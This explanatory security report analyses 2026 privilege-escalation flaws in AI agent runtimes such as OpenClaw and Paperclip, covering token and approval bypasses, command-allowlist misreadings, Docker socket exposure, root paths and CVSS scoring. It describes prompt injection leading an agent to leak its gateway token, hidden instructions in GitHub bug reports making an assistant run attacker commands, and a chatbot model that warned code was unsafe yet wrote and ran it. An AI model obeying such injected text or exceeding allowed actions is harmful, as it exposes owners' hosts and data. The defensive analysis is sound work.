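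According to OpenClaw's advisory, the gateway checked the requested scopes against the target device's record but not against the caller's own scopes. In the notation above, it tested R ⊆ D but not R ⊆ C. Because the caller received the new token, it gained administrator access it had never been granted. The omission is understandable because rotating a token doesn't change what the device itself is allowed to do.

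Version 2026.3.11 added the missing comparison, so callers can no longer create a device token with broader scopes than their own. To exploit the flaw before then, an attacker needed a credential with operator.pairing. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, tokens for phones paired by setup code lack that scope, so stealing such a phone would not have been enough. More likely sources of the credential were helper programs or teammates trusted to manage devices. It is unknown how many installations had either. An owner who runs OpenClaw alone and uses administrator credentials everywhere has no limited account for an attacker to promote.

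OpenClaw's documentation describes a second barrier, which lets a client logged in with a device token manage only its own device unless it has operator.admin. Under this rule, the helper program could not touch the desktop's token, and its own record would limit any token it rotated. The June version of the page included the same restriction.

### The role that the scope check left out

A token also carries a role, which token rotation did not check properly until version 2026.4.8 (CVE-2026-42422). According to the advisory, reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-33680* (2026), rotation could create or keep roles and scopes that had never been approved through pairing. A researcher at Tencent's Zhuque Lab reported the flaw, which has a score of 8.8.

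The rule must also check that the device's record contains the token's role, because comparing scopes is not enough. Nodes hold no operator scopes, so a node token has an empty scope list, and the empty set is a subset of every set. A request for a node token would therefore satisfy R ⊆ C ∩ D whoever made it. The advisory does not explain which roles an attacker could obtain, but approving a device as a node normally requires operator.admin, and a rotation that skipped the role check would have avoided that requirement.

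The maintainers changed token rotation so that it could no longer produce a token for an unapproved role, and re-tested that restriction before publishing. The advisory gives 2026.4.1 as the last affected version, but OSV's *CVE-2026-42422* (2026) also lists the releases from 2026.4.2 to 2026.4.7-1, so it is safer to treat every version before 2026.4.8 as vulnerable.

### Paperclip's self-approved key

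On a networked Paperclip installation, people sign in and belong to one or more companies, which hold the agents and their tasks. Instance administrators control the whole installation. Board access sits between these two levels and lets a user work with companies through Paperclip's API.

Before version 2026.416.0, an outsider could start with no account and end up running commands as the account that ran the Paperclip server (CVE-2026-41679, CVSS score 10.0). Layani traces the attack through three decisions:

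- **Registration.** By default, anybody could create an account, and Paperclip did not verify the email address.
- **Approval.** Paperclip had a procedure for authorizing a command-line client, in which a user approved a pending request and received a lasting board key. It allowed the user who had made the request to approve it.
- **Import.** Creating a company directly required an instance administrator. Importing one from a file also created a company, but it required only board access.

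An imported company could include an agent configured to run a command the importer chose. The importer automatically became a member of the new company, and so also passed Paperclip's check on who may start the company's agents.

Many command-line tools reasonably let users approve a login in their own browser, because the tool gains only the access the user already has. In Paperclip, however, self-approval gave a newly registered user lasting board access. A sound procedure would have limited the key to the approving account's rights or required approval from someone who already had board access.

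Paperclip's import route checked only for board access, although creating a company directly required an instance administrator. This was serious because an imported file could define programs for the server to run. The programmers had treated an import as moving data. The fix applies one shared check to both the preview and the import itself. Importing a new company now requires an instance administrator, and importing into an existing company requires access to that company.

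The Hacker News confirmed these changes in the source code. Registration remains open by default because Paperclip uses it to bring in new users, and neither account mentions a change to self-approval. A stranger may still be able to get a board key, but can no longer use it to import a new company. Owners who don't need open registration should turn it off, since strangers could exploit any other route that gives board users too much access.

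The flaw was easy to exploit once it became public. MITRE's *Paperclip Vulnerable to Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Import Authorization Bypass* (2026) dates from April 23, and in June Rapid7 published a module that automates the attack in Metasploit, a widely used security testing tool. The Hacker News had found no reports of real attacks using the flaw by early August. An owner whose server was reachable before the update should still look for unfamiliar accounts, keys, companies and agents.

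### Why the error came back

OpenClaw's repairs between late February and early April show how often the same kind of check was missing.

| Fixed in | Operation | Missing comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2026.2.25 | Connecting with the shared secret and an unpaired device | Declared scopes with a pairing record |
| 2026.3.11 | Rotating a device's token | New scopes with the caller's |
| 2026.3.12 | Connecting with the shared secret and no device | Declared scopes with any record on the server |
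| 2026.3.22 | Approving a device through the gateway's approval method | Requested scopes with the approver's |
| 2026.3.28 | Approving a device through a plugin's command | Requested scopes with the approver's |
| 2026.3.28 | Approving a node | Node's rights with the approver's |
| 2026.4.8 | Rotating a device's token | The token's role with the device's approved roles |

Four of these fixes added a comparison with the rights of the person making the request. After the maintainers added this comparison to rotation, a holder of operator.pairing could still approve a device that asked for administrator rights (OSV, *CVE-2026-35639*, 2026). Node approval also lacked the comparison (OSV, *CVE-2026-33577*, 2026).

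The plugin's command is the clearest case of a fix that another route bypassed. According to the title of the advisory reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-HC5H-PMR3-3497* (2026), the command "reopened device pairing escalation" (CVE-2026-33579). It called the gateway's central approval code without passing on the caller's scopes, so that code could not check the request against them and evidently let it through. The command worked and gave away administrator rights. If the central code had refused every call that lacked the caller's scopes, the command would have failed, and a user would soon have reported it.

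Suwansathit and colleagues find this pattern throughout OpenClaw, where each part of the program has its own rules for whom to trust. They count 13 advisories in which the code for a messaging service recognized permitted senders by a display name or username that people can change. The services are unrelated and each had its own code, but the same mistake recurred. They argue that a single shared function for identifying senders would have prevented all 13.

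Ordinary tests did not catch the mistake. Before the fix, one of OpenClaw's Telegram tests checked that the gateway admitted people by username, and it passed. The fix reversed the expected result, so the gateway must now refuse access in the same situation. Such tests confirm that permitted users get in, but a privilege check also needs tests in which a user with too few rights asks for more. The fixes for CVE-2026-22172 and Paperclip's import route both added tests of the affected paths.

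Paperclip had a related weakness. It assigned an anonymous identity to requests without a login and relied on each route to reject them. Some routes lacked that check, including one that returned the issues linked to an agent's run without checking whether the caller belonged to the company. Version 2026.416.0 added the missing checks. Layani recommends rejecting such requests by default and listing the few routes that anyone may use, so that a forgotten entry would block legitimate users instead of exposing a route.

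In *Beyond the Patch*, Garware (2026) tested how such a gap can escape notice when people check a fix by repeating the reported attack. The test used PraisonAI, which could load tools from a code file in its working directory. To fix CVE-2026-40287, the developers made this loading require the owner's consent in two places, but they missed an equivalent third place. Garware tried the original route and the missed one with harmless code. Version 4.5.139 ran the code on both routes. Version 4.6.31 blocked it on the original route but still ran it on the other, so anyone who repeated only the reported attack would have concluded that the flaw was gone. Version 4.6.32 closed the second route, which by then had its own identifier, CVE-2026-44334.

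Each of Garware's tests also had to show that the program still loaded tools when the owner had consented, because otherwise a program that rejected everything would look repaired. The experiment called the loading functions directly and did not reproduce an attack over the network. Five other comparisons in the paper cover single routes before and after a fix, so the paper shows that this can happen but not how often. Garware also found that the consent check first appears in the published package for version 4.5.140, although the vulnerability records list 4.5.139 as the fixed version, so an owner who installed 4.5.139 would have remained exposed.

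Suwansathit and colleagues propose a single checkpoint that examines what each request asks for and whether an operator, an agent or another session started it. Developers would then not have to remember the rule whenever they add a command. The paper doesn't build or test such a checkpoint, and it would be hard to get right because the rights a request needs depend on its contents. Approving a phone that requests only read access takes few rights, while approving a computer that offers to run system commands requires an administrator.

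For many requests, OpenClaw's gateway now works out the required scope from the contents before passing the request on. But the documentation calls this "only the first gate", and the code that handles pairing approvals still does its own, stricter check. The number of scopes also grew from six in June to ten in October, which gives programmers more combinations to get right.

Similar advisories have continued to appear. In one, a pairing code could be reused to ask for broader scopes before anyone had approved the device. In another, a device could restore its rights as a node after the owner had revoked them. In July, GitLab's advisory database added a case in which people allowed to message the agent could issue pairing codes without holding any scope for it, because they could reach the pairing function through chat instead of through the control channel, where the scopes apply.

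## How an administrator's access becomes commands on the host, and root

An intruder who holds operator.admin on an OpenClaw gateway may still face approval rules that restrict which commands run, a container that confines the agent's commands, or both. By default, OpenClaw runs commands without asking for approval. On a stricter installation, the intruder can relax the rules, find a setting that makes the gateway start a program, or weaken the container. Whether the commands run as root depends mostly on which account the owner used to start the gateway.

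### One channel for commands and for the rules on commands

OpenClaw's control channel carries both command requests and changes to the approval rules. An administrator can therefore relax the rules and then send a command, as depthfirst's page did with a token stolen through CVE-2026-25253. For clients with fewer rights, scopes separate permission to request commands from permission to change the rules.

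Before version 2026.2.2, a client with only operator.write could get around this division by answering an approval prompt in a chat message, so the same phone or helper program could request a command and approve it. According to GCVE's *GHSA-mqpw-46fh-299h*, the gateway now accepts such answers only from clients that hold operator.approvals or operator.admin. The advisory recommended that owners who could not update stop giving write-only tokens to clients they didn't trust, although the scope had seemed to make that safe.

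### Three flaws between a tool call and the host

Suwansathit and colleagues trace how one tool call by the model can lead to commands running on the user's machine. They worked this out from the code that OpenClaw's maintainers changed in February 2026, and they describe the flaws involved as moderate or high in severity.

Something the model reads can mislead it into naming the attacker's server as the gateway in a tool call, and OpenClaw then sends its token to that server. The attacker uses the token to log in to the real gateway and adds programs to the list of commands that a node runs without approval. The node will then run those programs with the full rights of its account.

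| Part of OpenClaw | What its developers assumed | What the patch removed |
|---|---|---|
| Code for outgoing messages, which accepted a gateway address from its caller | The caller was trustworthy, though it could be an agent | The caller's choice of address; the code uses the configured gateway |
| Agent tools, which accepted a gateway address from the model | Callers would name only safe hosts | Every address except the gateway's own port on the loopback address and the remote gateway the owner has configured |
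| The function that relays commands to nodes, which also relayed changes to their approval rules | Anyone allowed to run commands may change the rules on them | The two requests that read and change approval rules |

Each assumption holds as long as only the owner can call the code. The study uses the chain to support its proposal for a single checkpoint that could examine the whole sequence, from the model's tool call to the shell on the node.

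The third patch restored the difference between operator.write and operator.admin. According to the release notes for OpenClaw 2026.2.14, changes to a node's approval rules now have to go through separate, administrator-only methods. This stops someone who has stolen a device token with operator.write from changing those rules. It would not have stopped the attacker in the study's chain, because the gateway's shared token already grants administrator rights. The first two patches stop that attacker by preventing the token from leaking.

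Suwansathit and colleagues call the path unauthenticated because the attacker starts with no credential. The maintainers' advisory on the gateway address, which OSV reproduces, instead describes a flaw open only to people who can invoke the agent's tools, normally authenticated operators, and "not a drive-by issue" for strangers on the internet. The maintainers are right if the model calls a tool only because its operator wants it to. But an agent that reads web pages and email can make the call on a stranger's behalf, and then the study's description is more accurate.

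However, the attack was more limited than the study suggests. To use the token, the attacker has to reach the gateway, which takes a further step if the gateway listens only on the loopback address. The chain had also probably stopped working in version 2026.2.3. Since then, a tool call that names a different gateway has had to supply its own token, so the saved one should not have been sent. That would explain why the advisory, which covers versions up to 2026.2.13, mentions failed connections and some probing of the internal network but no stolen token.

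The severity ratings also need correcting. For the last step, the study cites an advisory for a different but related flaw, CVE-2026-28466, which the maintainers rated critical. Averlon's *OpenClaw Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Node Invoke Approval Bypass* gives it a score of 10, and VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.2.14* gives it 9.4. It is a poor example of how middling flaws add up, because an attacker with operator.write could use it to execute commands without the other flaws.

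A related flaw was in how a node learns that the user has approved a command. The gateway asks the user, then marks the request as approved and sends it to the node. The node trusted the mark because it came from the gateway. But the gateway also copied other fields from the client's request without checking them, so a client could add the mark itself and bypass the user prompt.

Since version 2026.2.14, the gateway removes any such mark that a client supplies. It adds its own only if it has a record of an approval that matches the request, and only for the device that asked. It also forwards only the fields on a fixed list, which guards against any internal fields added later. Owners unable to update could block remote commands at the gateway or set each node to refuse them.

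After these repairs, OpenClaw fixed another flaw in node approvals in version 2026.6.5, according to the security tracker of NixOS, a Linux distribution. The flaw allowed actions beyond the caller's permissions when the environment settings did not match.

### Rules that misread the command

An allowlist works only if the runtime can tell what a command will do. OpenClaw judged this from the command's text, and Suwansathit and colleagues attribute 77 of the 470 advisories to this part of the program. They examine three that the maintainers patched between February 22 and 24, 2026:

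- **Commands split over two lines.** The shell joins the two lines before it runs them. OpenClaw's check did not, and could miss a second command hidden in the first.
- **Programs that contain other programs.** Some Unix tools pack dozens of utilities into one file, including a shell. An owner who chose to always allow such a tool, after seeing it do one thing, had allowed everything its shell could run.
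- **Shortened options.** OpenClaw banned certain options of otherwise harmless programs. Many of those programs also accept an abbreviated option name, which the ban did not cover.

The maintainers fixed the three flaws separately. OpenClaw now rejects commands split this way, looks inside the bundled tools it recognizes, and expands abbreviated options before checking them against the ban. The study attributes all three flaws to the mistaken belief that a command's text reveals what it does. It suggests starting allowed programs directly, without a shell, to leave less text to misread.

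The same mistake occurred in a commercial product with stricter reviews. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that IBM researchers carried out in 2025. One tested an assistant that reads bug reports on GitHub and proposes repairs. The assistant could run only listed commands, and its developers had built the list from the commands that agents used most often in benchmark tests. They had also banned particular options and blocked output redirection. The testers still ran commands of their choice, because two ordinary utilities on the list have little-known features that start other programs.

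The testers needed no account on the assistant's servers to do this. They wrote instructions into a bug report, hid them in formatting that GitHub does not display, and relied on the owner of the code repository to tag the report for analysis. The owner couldn't consent to instructions that GitHub didn't show, though the developers had argued that by tagging the report the owner was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent." IBM had access to the source code and tested a copy outside the live service, but the researchers think a patient outsider could have learned enough from the assistant's replies to carry out the attack.

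### Settings that start programs

Some settings name a program for the runtime to start, so anyone who can change one of them can run commands. Paperclip's command-running adapter and AutoGen Studio's MCP endpoint worked this way by design, and a setting in OpenClaw did so by accident.

OpenClaw lets the owner specify where certain command-line tools are installed. Before using a tool, the gateway looked it up by passing this setting to a shell. A shell treats some characters as instructions, so a value that contained more than a file name could make it run something else. GCVE's *OpenClaw vulnerable to Unauthenticated Local RCE via WebSocket config.apply* (2026) describes how a program on the same computer could write the setting over the control channel without logging in (CVE-2026-25593). The gateway checked only the form of new settings before saving them, so it accepted a text field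 that contained a command.

The gateway could have prevented the attack by requiring a login for changes to the settings, accepting only plain file names and paths, or looking up the tool without a shell. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25593* (2026) gives 2026.1.20 as the first fixed version. CISA's assessment of February 9 recorded no exploitation.

According to the advisory, the commands run "as the gateway process user", so the severity depends on who else uses the machine. A program already running under the owner's account gains almost nothing, since it can already read the owner's files, but a program belonging to another user gains the owner's account. If the owner runs the gateway as root, any local program gains root. The advisory mentions only local programs, but the gateway did not yet check the Origin header in January, so a hostile web page may also have been able to reach the setting.

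The second product that IBM tested was a platform for building chatbots. By design, it let customers write their own tools in Python and ran that code on its own servers. The language model offered little protection. When Eykholt and colleagues asked it for code that would connect the server to an outside machine, it output a warning that the code might be unsafe, then wrote and ran it. Customers could also run their tools from a debugging page without involving the model.

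The developers had assumed that customers would add security measures before putting a chatbot into service. That makes sense for the customer's own data, but it doesn't protect the platform. The platform was executing strangers' code from the first day of testing, so it needed a strong container around that code whatever the customers did later.

OpenClaw's agent could also change some protected settings itself. According to OSV, version 2026.4.20 fixed this, shortly before version 2026.4.23 added the stricter list of permitted changes.

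### Container options that give away the host

A container is supposed to limit the damage a hostile command can do. The options the runtime uses to start the container determine how much it limits that damage.

On Linux, a background service called the Docker daemon starts the containers, and it normally runs as root. Other programs send it commands through a socket, a special file on the host. The daemon carries out any command it receives there, including one to start a new container with the host's whole disk attached, so write access to the socket is equivalent to root on the host. A container does not normally have access to the socket, but its owner can share it, usually so that software inside can build or manage other containers.

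OpenClaw's sandbox took three kinds of options from its settings and passed them to Docker unchecked.

| Option | Ordinary use | What an unsafe value gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Bind mounts, which make a host folder or file appear in the container | Sharing a project folder with the agent | The Docker socket, and through it the host |
| Network mode | Keeping the container offline or on a network of its own | The host's network, including servers that listen only on its loopback address |
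| Security profiles (seccomp and AppArmor) | Limiting what the container may ask of the operating system | Those limits, which makes other flaws easier to exploit |

Host networking matters especially for agent runtimes because it lets the agent's commands connect to a gateway on the host's loopback address. The container's separate network normally prevents this.

The developers had assumed that the settings came from the owner, who could be trusted not to sabotage the sandbox. Suwansathit and colleagues name three other possible sources: a malicious plugin, a tampered settings file, and an agent session that can write to the settings. OpenClaw's own tests even used the dangerous case, the Docker socket, as their example of a bind mount, and the code passed it on as intended.

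OpenClaw 2026.2.15 fixed the flaw (CVE-2026-27002). MITRE's *CVE-2026-27002* (2026) describes three layers of protection. OpenClaw rejects host networking and disabled security profiles when it reads the settings, checks the options again just before it creates the container, and reports dangerous ones in its security audit. The check on bind mounts blocks the Docker socket and system folders such as those for configuration, devices and startup files. It also blocks any folder that contains one of these, since sharing the socket's parent folder would share the socket too, and follows symbolic links to find a path's actual location.

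The repair added 691 lines and removed 6. According to the study, this ratio shows that OpenClaw had no isolation of its own: the sandbox was as strong as Docker's defaults, and nothing stopped a setting from turning those off. The code from before the patch supports this reading, since it copied each option straight into the command to Docker. The ratio alone is weaker evidence, because the new checking module accounts for only 208 of the added lines, and a careful patch with many tests would produce a similar ratio in any project. The small number of removed lines is stronger evidence, because it reflects the lack of an existing check to correct. In OpenClaw's messaging adapters, by contrast, the study found that developers could usually fix a flaw by deleting code, such as the lines that accepted a sender's display name.

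A list of forbidden folders also has limits, because it can't include the document folders that owners want the agent to work on. Anything the owner shares with write access remains exposed to every command in the container, including scripts the owner will later run on the host. The owner is best placed to catch this because they know what is in the folder.

An intruder with operator.admin rarely needs a flaw of this kind, because an administrator can make commands run outside the container. Such a flaw is useful to anything that can influence the settings without administering the gateway, especially a plugin or the agent. Of the study's 470 advisories, 39 concern the container boundary, with 2 rated critical and 14 high.

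An attacker does not always have to leave the container to reach something valuable. In both of IBM's tests, running a command inside it was enough. The GitHub assistant's container had access to cloud storage that held copies of other customers' repositories. The chatbot platform's container could connect freely to the internet and contained certificates and the addresses of internal services. Its storage also kept files between sessions, so one customer might find what another had left behind.

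On Macs and Windows PCs, Docker Desktop runs the daemon in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Control of the daemon therefore gives root in that machine and access to whatever the owner shares with it. Researchers showed in July 2026 that shared folders can break a virtual machine's isolation.

### When the commands run as root

A command has the rights of the gateway or node that launched it, because a new process on a Unix system inherits its parent's account and group memberships. The exceptions are a few programs that deliberately switch accounts. OpenClaw's advisories reflect this. For example, one reproduced by OSV covers approved scripts that someone could alter before they ran. It describes the harm as code running "as the OpenClaw runtime user" and does not mention root.

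So root often takes no further flaw. The owner has arranged it already, usually without thinking of it as a security decision.

**The runtime runs as root.** The first login on a newly rented server is often root, and everything started from that login also runs as root. Installing the runtime as a background service can have the same effect, because systemd, the service manager on most Linux systems, runs system services as root unless their settings files specify another account. In daily use, the owner notices only that permission errors disappear. Processes in a Docker container also run as root by default, which is another reason not to weaken the container with the options above.

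**The account controls containers.** Docker creates a group on Linux whose members can use the daemon's socket without a password. Installation guides commonly suggest joining it, because otherwise every Docker command needs administrator rights. Membership gives the account the same power over the host as a container that has the socket. A runtime that starts its own sandboxes needs access to a daemon, so sandboxing the agent can give the gateway's account the equivalent of root access. An intruder with operator.admin who moves commands onto the host can then get root. Docker's rootless mode avoids this by running the daemon under an ordinary account.

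**The account can use sudo without a password.** The sudo program runs commands as root for listed users, normally after asking for their password. Many cloud server images remove this requirement for the first account, since its owner logs in with a cryptographic key and may have no password. A command that the gateway starts under this account can then use sudo to become root. Some owners allow sudo without a password for only one program, which is safer only if that program can't start others. The IBM testers got past their allowlist through a program that could start others.

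Software that needs root for only a few tasks often leaves those to a small helper that runs as root. The main program runs under an ordinary account and communicates with the helper through a socket. This design is sound if the helper checks who is connecting and offers only a few fixed actions, such as restarting one service, but it fails if the helper runs any command it receives.

A portable Wi-Fi router on sale in 2026 had such a helper. According to MITRE, it was debugging code that the manufacturer had left in the product, and it ran as root and required no login. The router is not an agent runtime, but it shows that a privileged program that trusts its input can give root to anyone who can reach its socket. Security Point Break (2026) reported on June 5 that the manufacturer had promised a firmware update but had not yet released it. Owners of such a device can only keep people they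 don't know off its network until the update appears, and then install it.

ZAI Shell, an agent for maintaining and repairing computer systems, had a related flaw, though it had no built-in root helper. Its users could share a terminal over the network. While sharing was on, the program accepted connections without any authentication, according to OSV's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via P2P Sharing in ZAI-Shell* (2026) (CVE-2026-25807). Version 9.0.3 fixed this. A stranger who connected would presumably have had the rights of the person who started the program, and people who repair systems often work as root.

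An OpenClaw owner can find out in a few minutes which of these cases applies by checking which account the gateway runs under, whether that account belongs to the Docker group, whether it can use sudo without a password, and which root programs on the machine accept connections from it. Every paired node needs the same checks, because the gateway's administrator can reach them all. VulnCheck names developers' workstations and the machines that build and test software as likely victims of CVE-2026-28466. Build machines deserve the closest look, because they often have Docker access and password-free sudo so that automated jobs can install what they need.

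## How CVSS scores these flaws and what the scores leave out

Many of the flaws described so far have a severity score, such as 8.8 for the link that leaked OpenClaw's token. The scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which belongs to FIRST, a US nonprofit that supports computer security response teams. They run from 0 to 10, and FIRST rates 4.0 to 6.9 as Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as High and 9.0 or above as Critical.

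Most publishers give only the base score, which rates the flaw itself under a reasonable worst case. The base score doesn't reflect who runs the software or whether anyone is attacking it.

### The metrics and formula of version 3.1

A CVSS 3.1 score is based on eight judgments about a flaw. Seven have numerical weights, and the eighth, Scope, determines which version of the formula applies.

| Metric | What the scorer judges | Values and weights |
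|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | How remote the attacker can be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (if Scope is Changed, Low is 0.68 and High 0.5) |
| User Interaction | Whether somebody else has to do something | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
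| Scope | Whether the damage crosses a security boundary | Unchanged or Changed |
| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability | How much the attacker can read, alter or shut down | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 (for each) |

Scope depends on what FIRST calls a security authority, meaning an application, operating system or sandbox that decides who may use which resources. If a flaw in a component under one authority lets an attacker harm a component under another, Scope is Changed. An escape from a container to its host is a clear case.

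The calculation combines the three kinds of damage into an impact sub-score (ISS), then adds a figure for how easy the attack is:

- ISS = 1 − (1 − Confidentiality) × (1 − Integrity) × (1 − Availability)
- Impact = 6.42 × ISS if Scope is Unchanged, or 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵ if it is Changed
- Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack Vector × Attack Complexity × Privileges Required × User Interaction
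- Score = Impact + Exploitability, multiplied by 1.08 if Scope is Changed

The score can't exceed 10, and CVSS always rounds it up to the next tenth. A flaw with no impact scores 0.

A working group at FIRST sorted real vulnerabilities into severity bands, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the constants in the CVSS formula until its scores roughly matched those bands. The group accepted errors of up to half a point, so a combination of metrics that it considered High can score from 6.6 to 9.3. The difference between an 8.8 (High) and a 9.0 (Critical) is well within that margin.

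### CVE-2026-32922, step by step

CVE-2026-32922, the flaw in OpenClaw's token rotation, let a holder of operator.pairing obtain an administrator's token. The security company VulnCheck scored it, and OpenCVE (2026) reproduces the vector, the standard abbreviated list of a flaw's metrics. VulnCheck judged that the attack works over the network, has Low complexity, and requires Low privileges and no help from a victim. It rated Scope as Changed and the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability each as High.

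1. ISS = 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.9148.
2. Impact = 7.52 × 0.8858 − 3.25 × 0.8948¹⁵ = 6.661 − 0.614 = 6.048, or 6.0 to one decimal place.
3. Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.68 × 0.85 = 3.110, or 3.1.
4. 1.08 × (6.048 + 3.110) = 9.890, which rounds up to 9.9.

The next table changes one judgment at a time and leaves the others as VulnCheck set them.

| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 9.9 |
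| Privileges Required: None | 10.0 |
| Availability: None | 9.6 |
| Privileges Required: High | 9.1 |
| User Interaction: Required | 9.0 |
| Attack Vector: Local | 8.8 |
| Scope: Unchanged | 8.8 |
| Attack Complexity: High | 8.5 |

VulnCheck could reasonably have rated the privileges required as High, because FIRST reserves that value for significant control over the vulnerable component and operator.pairing covers the management of all paired devices. The flaw would still have been Critical, since its score before rounding would have been 9.001 and Critical starts at 9.0.

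Scope makes more difference. According to VulnCheck, the stolen administrator rights let the attacker run commands on connected nodes. These are often separate computers with their own operating systems, which supports rating Scope as Changed. But FIRST treats a component that serves only one other component as part of that other component, so a device that exists only to serve the gateway would not count as a separate scope. Most nodes are phones and laptops that people also use for other things, so VulnCheck's reading fits them better.

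### One click, or no login at all

GCVE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) reproduces MITRE's vector for the token leak. The vector lists no required privileges, required user interaction, Unchanged Scope, and High impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. The impact subscore of 5.873 and the exploitability subscore of 2.835 add up to 8.708, which CVSS rounds up to 8.8.

The token rotation flaw also scores 8.8 if its Scope is Unchanged. The scores match because Low privileges and a required user action both have a weight of 0.62, and None has a weight of 0.85 in both metrics. An attack by a stranger who needs a victim to open a page therefore scores the same as one by an insider who needs nobody's help, even though quite different people could carry out the two attacks.

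Both flaws let an intruder administer the gateway and reach its nodes, so it is hard to see why only one would cross a boundary. If MITRE had judged the link flaw's Scope to be Changed, as the other flaw's was, the link flaw would have scored 9.6, against 9.9 for the other. With Scope Unchanged for both, each would score 8.8. The 1.1-point gap between the published scores comes more from the two organizations' readings of Scope than from any difference between the flaws.

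The same arithmetic may explain why Cline Kanban's public advisory scores the flaw 9.6 while Layani, who found it, scores it 9.7. No combination of base metrics in version 3.1 produces 9.7. However, version 3.1 has a second formula, with slightly different constants, that system owners can use to adjust a score to their own circumstances. Without any adjustment, this formula gives 9.680 for a one-click flaw with Changed Scope and full impact, and that rounds up to 9.7. The advisory and Layani may have rated the flaw the same way but used different formulas.

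PraisonAI's gateway accepted every connection, a flaw that scored 9.1. In the vector that OSV reproduces, the attacker needs no privileges or user interaction, Scope is Unchanged, the losses of confidentiality and integrity are High, and the loss of availability is None. A Low loss of availability would raise the score to 9.4, and a High loss would raise it to 9.8. None seems too low for a flaw that lets strangers send any message to agents with tools, since somebody who can run an agent's tools can presumably also keep it busy or break something it depends on. How much they could do depends on the tools the owner had installed.

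A flaw with Unchanged Scope can't score more than 9.8 in CVSS 3.1. If the 10.0 for Ruflo's open bridge is a version 3.1 score, the scorer must have judged that the damage went beyond the bridge. Commands on the bridge ran under an ordinary account inside a container, so the risk to the host only weakly supports that judgment. The stored API keys support it better because they give access to accounts at other companies.

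### Version 4.0 replaces the formula with a table

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* retires Scope, which was a crude way to record damage outside the vulnerable system. A scorer now rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any subsequent systems, meaning everything outside it. For the token rotation flaw, the gateway would be the vulnerable system and the nodes the subsequent ones. A scorer who thinks an attacker could read files on the nodes but not shut them down can rate those effects separately.

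CVSS 4.0 also divides user interaction into Passive, when the victim only does something ordinary, and Active, when the victim has to take a deliberate step. Before OpenClaw fixed the link flaw, opening a page was enough to trigger it. After version 2026.1.29, the user also had to confirm the new gateway address. That confirmation could lower the score under CVSS 4.0 but not under 3.1, which classes both situations as Required.

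The new version of CVSS bases scores on a published table instead of a weighted formula. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the developers sorted about 15 million possible vectors into 270 groups of comparable severity, asked experts to compare vectors from the groups, and ranked the groups by the answers. The most severe vectors in a group get the group's score from the table, and the others get slightly less, depending on how far they are from the top of the group and how much lower the neighboring groups score.

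VulnCheck's 4.0 vector for CVE-2026-32922 has High impact on both the gateway and the systems behind it. Only the attacker's need for some privileges keeps the flaw out of a more severe group. Nothing in its group ranks higher, so it gets the group's full table score of 9.4. A flaw with the same impact that needed no privileges but required Passive user interaction would also be at the top of this group and score 9.4. Version 4.0 thus still gives the same score to an attack by an insider and one by an outsider who sends a victim a link.

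VulnCheck scored the flaw 9.9 under CVSS 3.1 and 9.4 under CVSS 4.0, using the same facts, and both scores entered the record on the same day. The lower score reflects the change of version, not a reassessment of the flaw. Comparing a 3.1 score for one flaw with a 4.0 score for another can mislead for the same reason, and many lists mix the two without labeling them.

### Scorers who disagree

VulDB's *CVE-2026-32922 in OpenClaw* (2026) gives the same flaw a base score of 8.1, which is High rather than Critical. The entry in VulDB, a commercial vulnerability database, shows no vector for the score, although FIRST requires anyone who publishes CVSS scores to publish the vector too. Without the vector, readers can't check the score, because several combinations of metrics produce 8.1.

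VulDB may have reached 8.1 by averaging scores. If its own assessment had Unchanged Scope and Low loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, the formula would give 6.3, and the mean of 6.3 and VulnCheck's 9.9 is exactly 8.1. The score would then combine two very different assessments, which matters to a reader choosing between "High" and "Critical". NVD, the US government's National Vulnerability Database, had not provided its own CVSS 4.0 assessment and displayed VulnCheck's.

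NVD's analysts score many flaws independently and publish comparisons with the original scores. These comparisons cover other software, but the disagreements resemble those over agent runtimes. In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Wordfence as of 02/13/2025* (2025), an analyst rejected a Changed Scope rating from Wordfence, a security company for WordPress sites, commenting "No identification of security boundaries being crossed." The two agreed on six of the eight metrics.

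NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Zscaler, Inc. as of 10/11/2025* (2025) includes CVE-2023-28799, a flaw for which NVD and Zscaler, a maker of network security products, agreed on only three of the eight base metrics. Zscaler judged that the attack was complex and required an account but no action by another user. NVD's analyst judged that it was simple and required no account, but that someone had to click a link. Zscaler knew its product better, while NVD's analysts normally work from the published description. When that description lacks detail, the scores may differ only because the scorers had different information.

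CVE-2026-44112 has the widest published gap between scores of any OpenClaw flaw. It is one of four flaws that the security company Cyera disclosed in May, and it let code in the sandbox write files outside its permitted folder. The Hacker News' *Four OpenClaw Flaws Enable Data Theft, Privilege Escalation, and Persistence* (2026) prints two scores for it, 9.6 and 6.3, without vectors. An administrator would install the update immediately for a 9.6 but might wait until the next month for a 6.3. A related flaw, which allowed reading but not writing, has scores of 7.7 and 6.3, so the lower scores don't distinguish between stealing a file and planting one.

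### What a base score omits

A CVSS base score rates one flaw at a time. The four OpenClaw flaws that Cyera reported could do more harm in combination. According to The Hacker News, an attacker who already had code running in the sandbox, for example through a malicious plugin or prompt injection, could use two of the flaws to collect credentials. A third gave the attacker the owner's control over the runtime, because OpenClaw accepted a client's unverified claim to belong to the owner. The attacker could then use the fourth, a file-writing flaw, to leave a backdoor. OpenClaw fixed all four in version 2026.4.22 and now determines ownership from the client's token.

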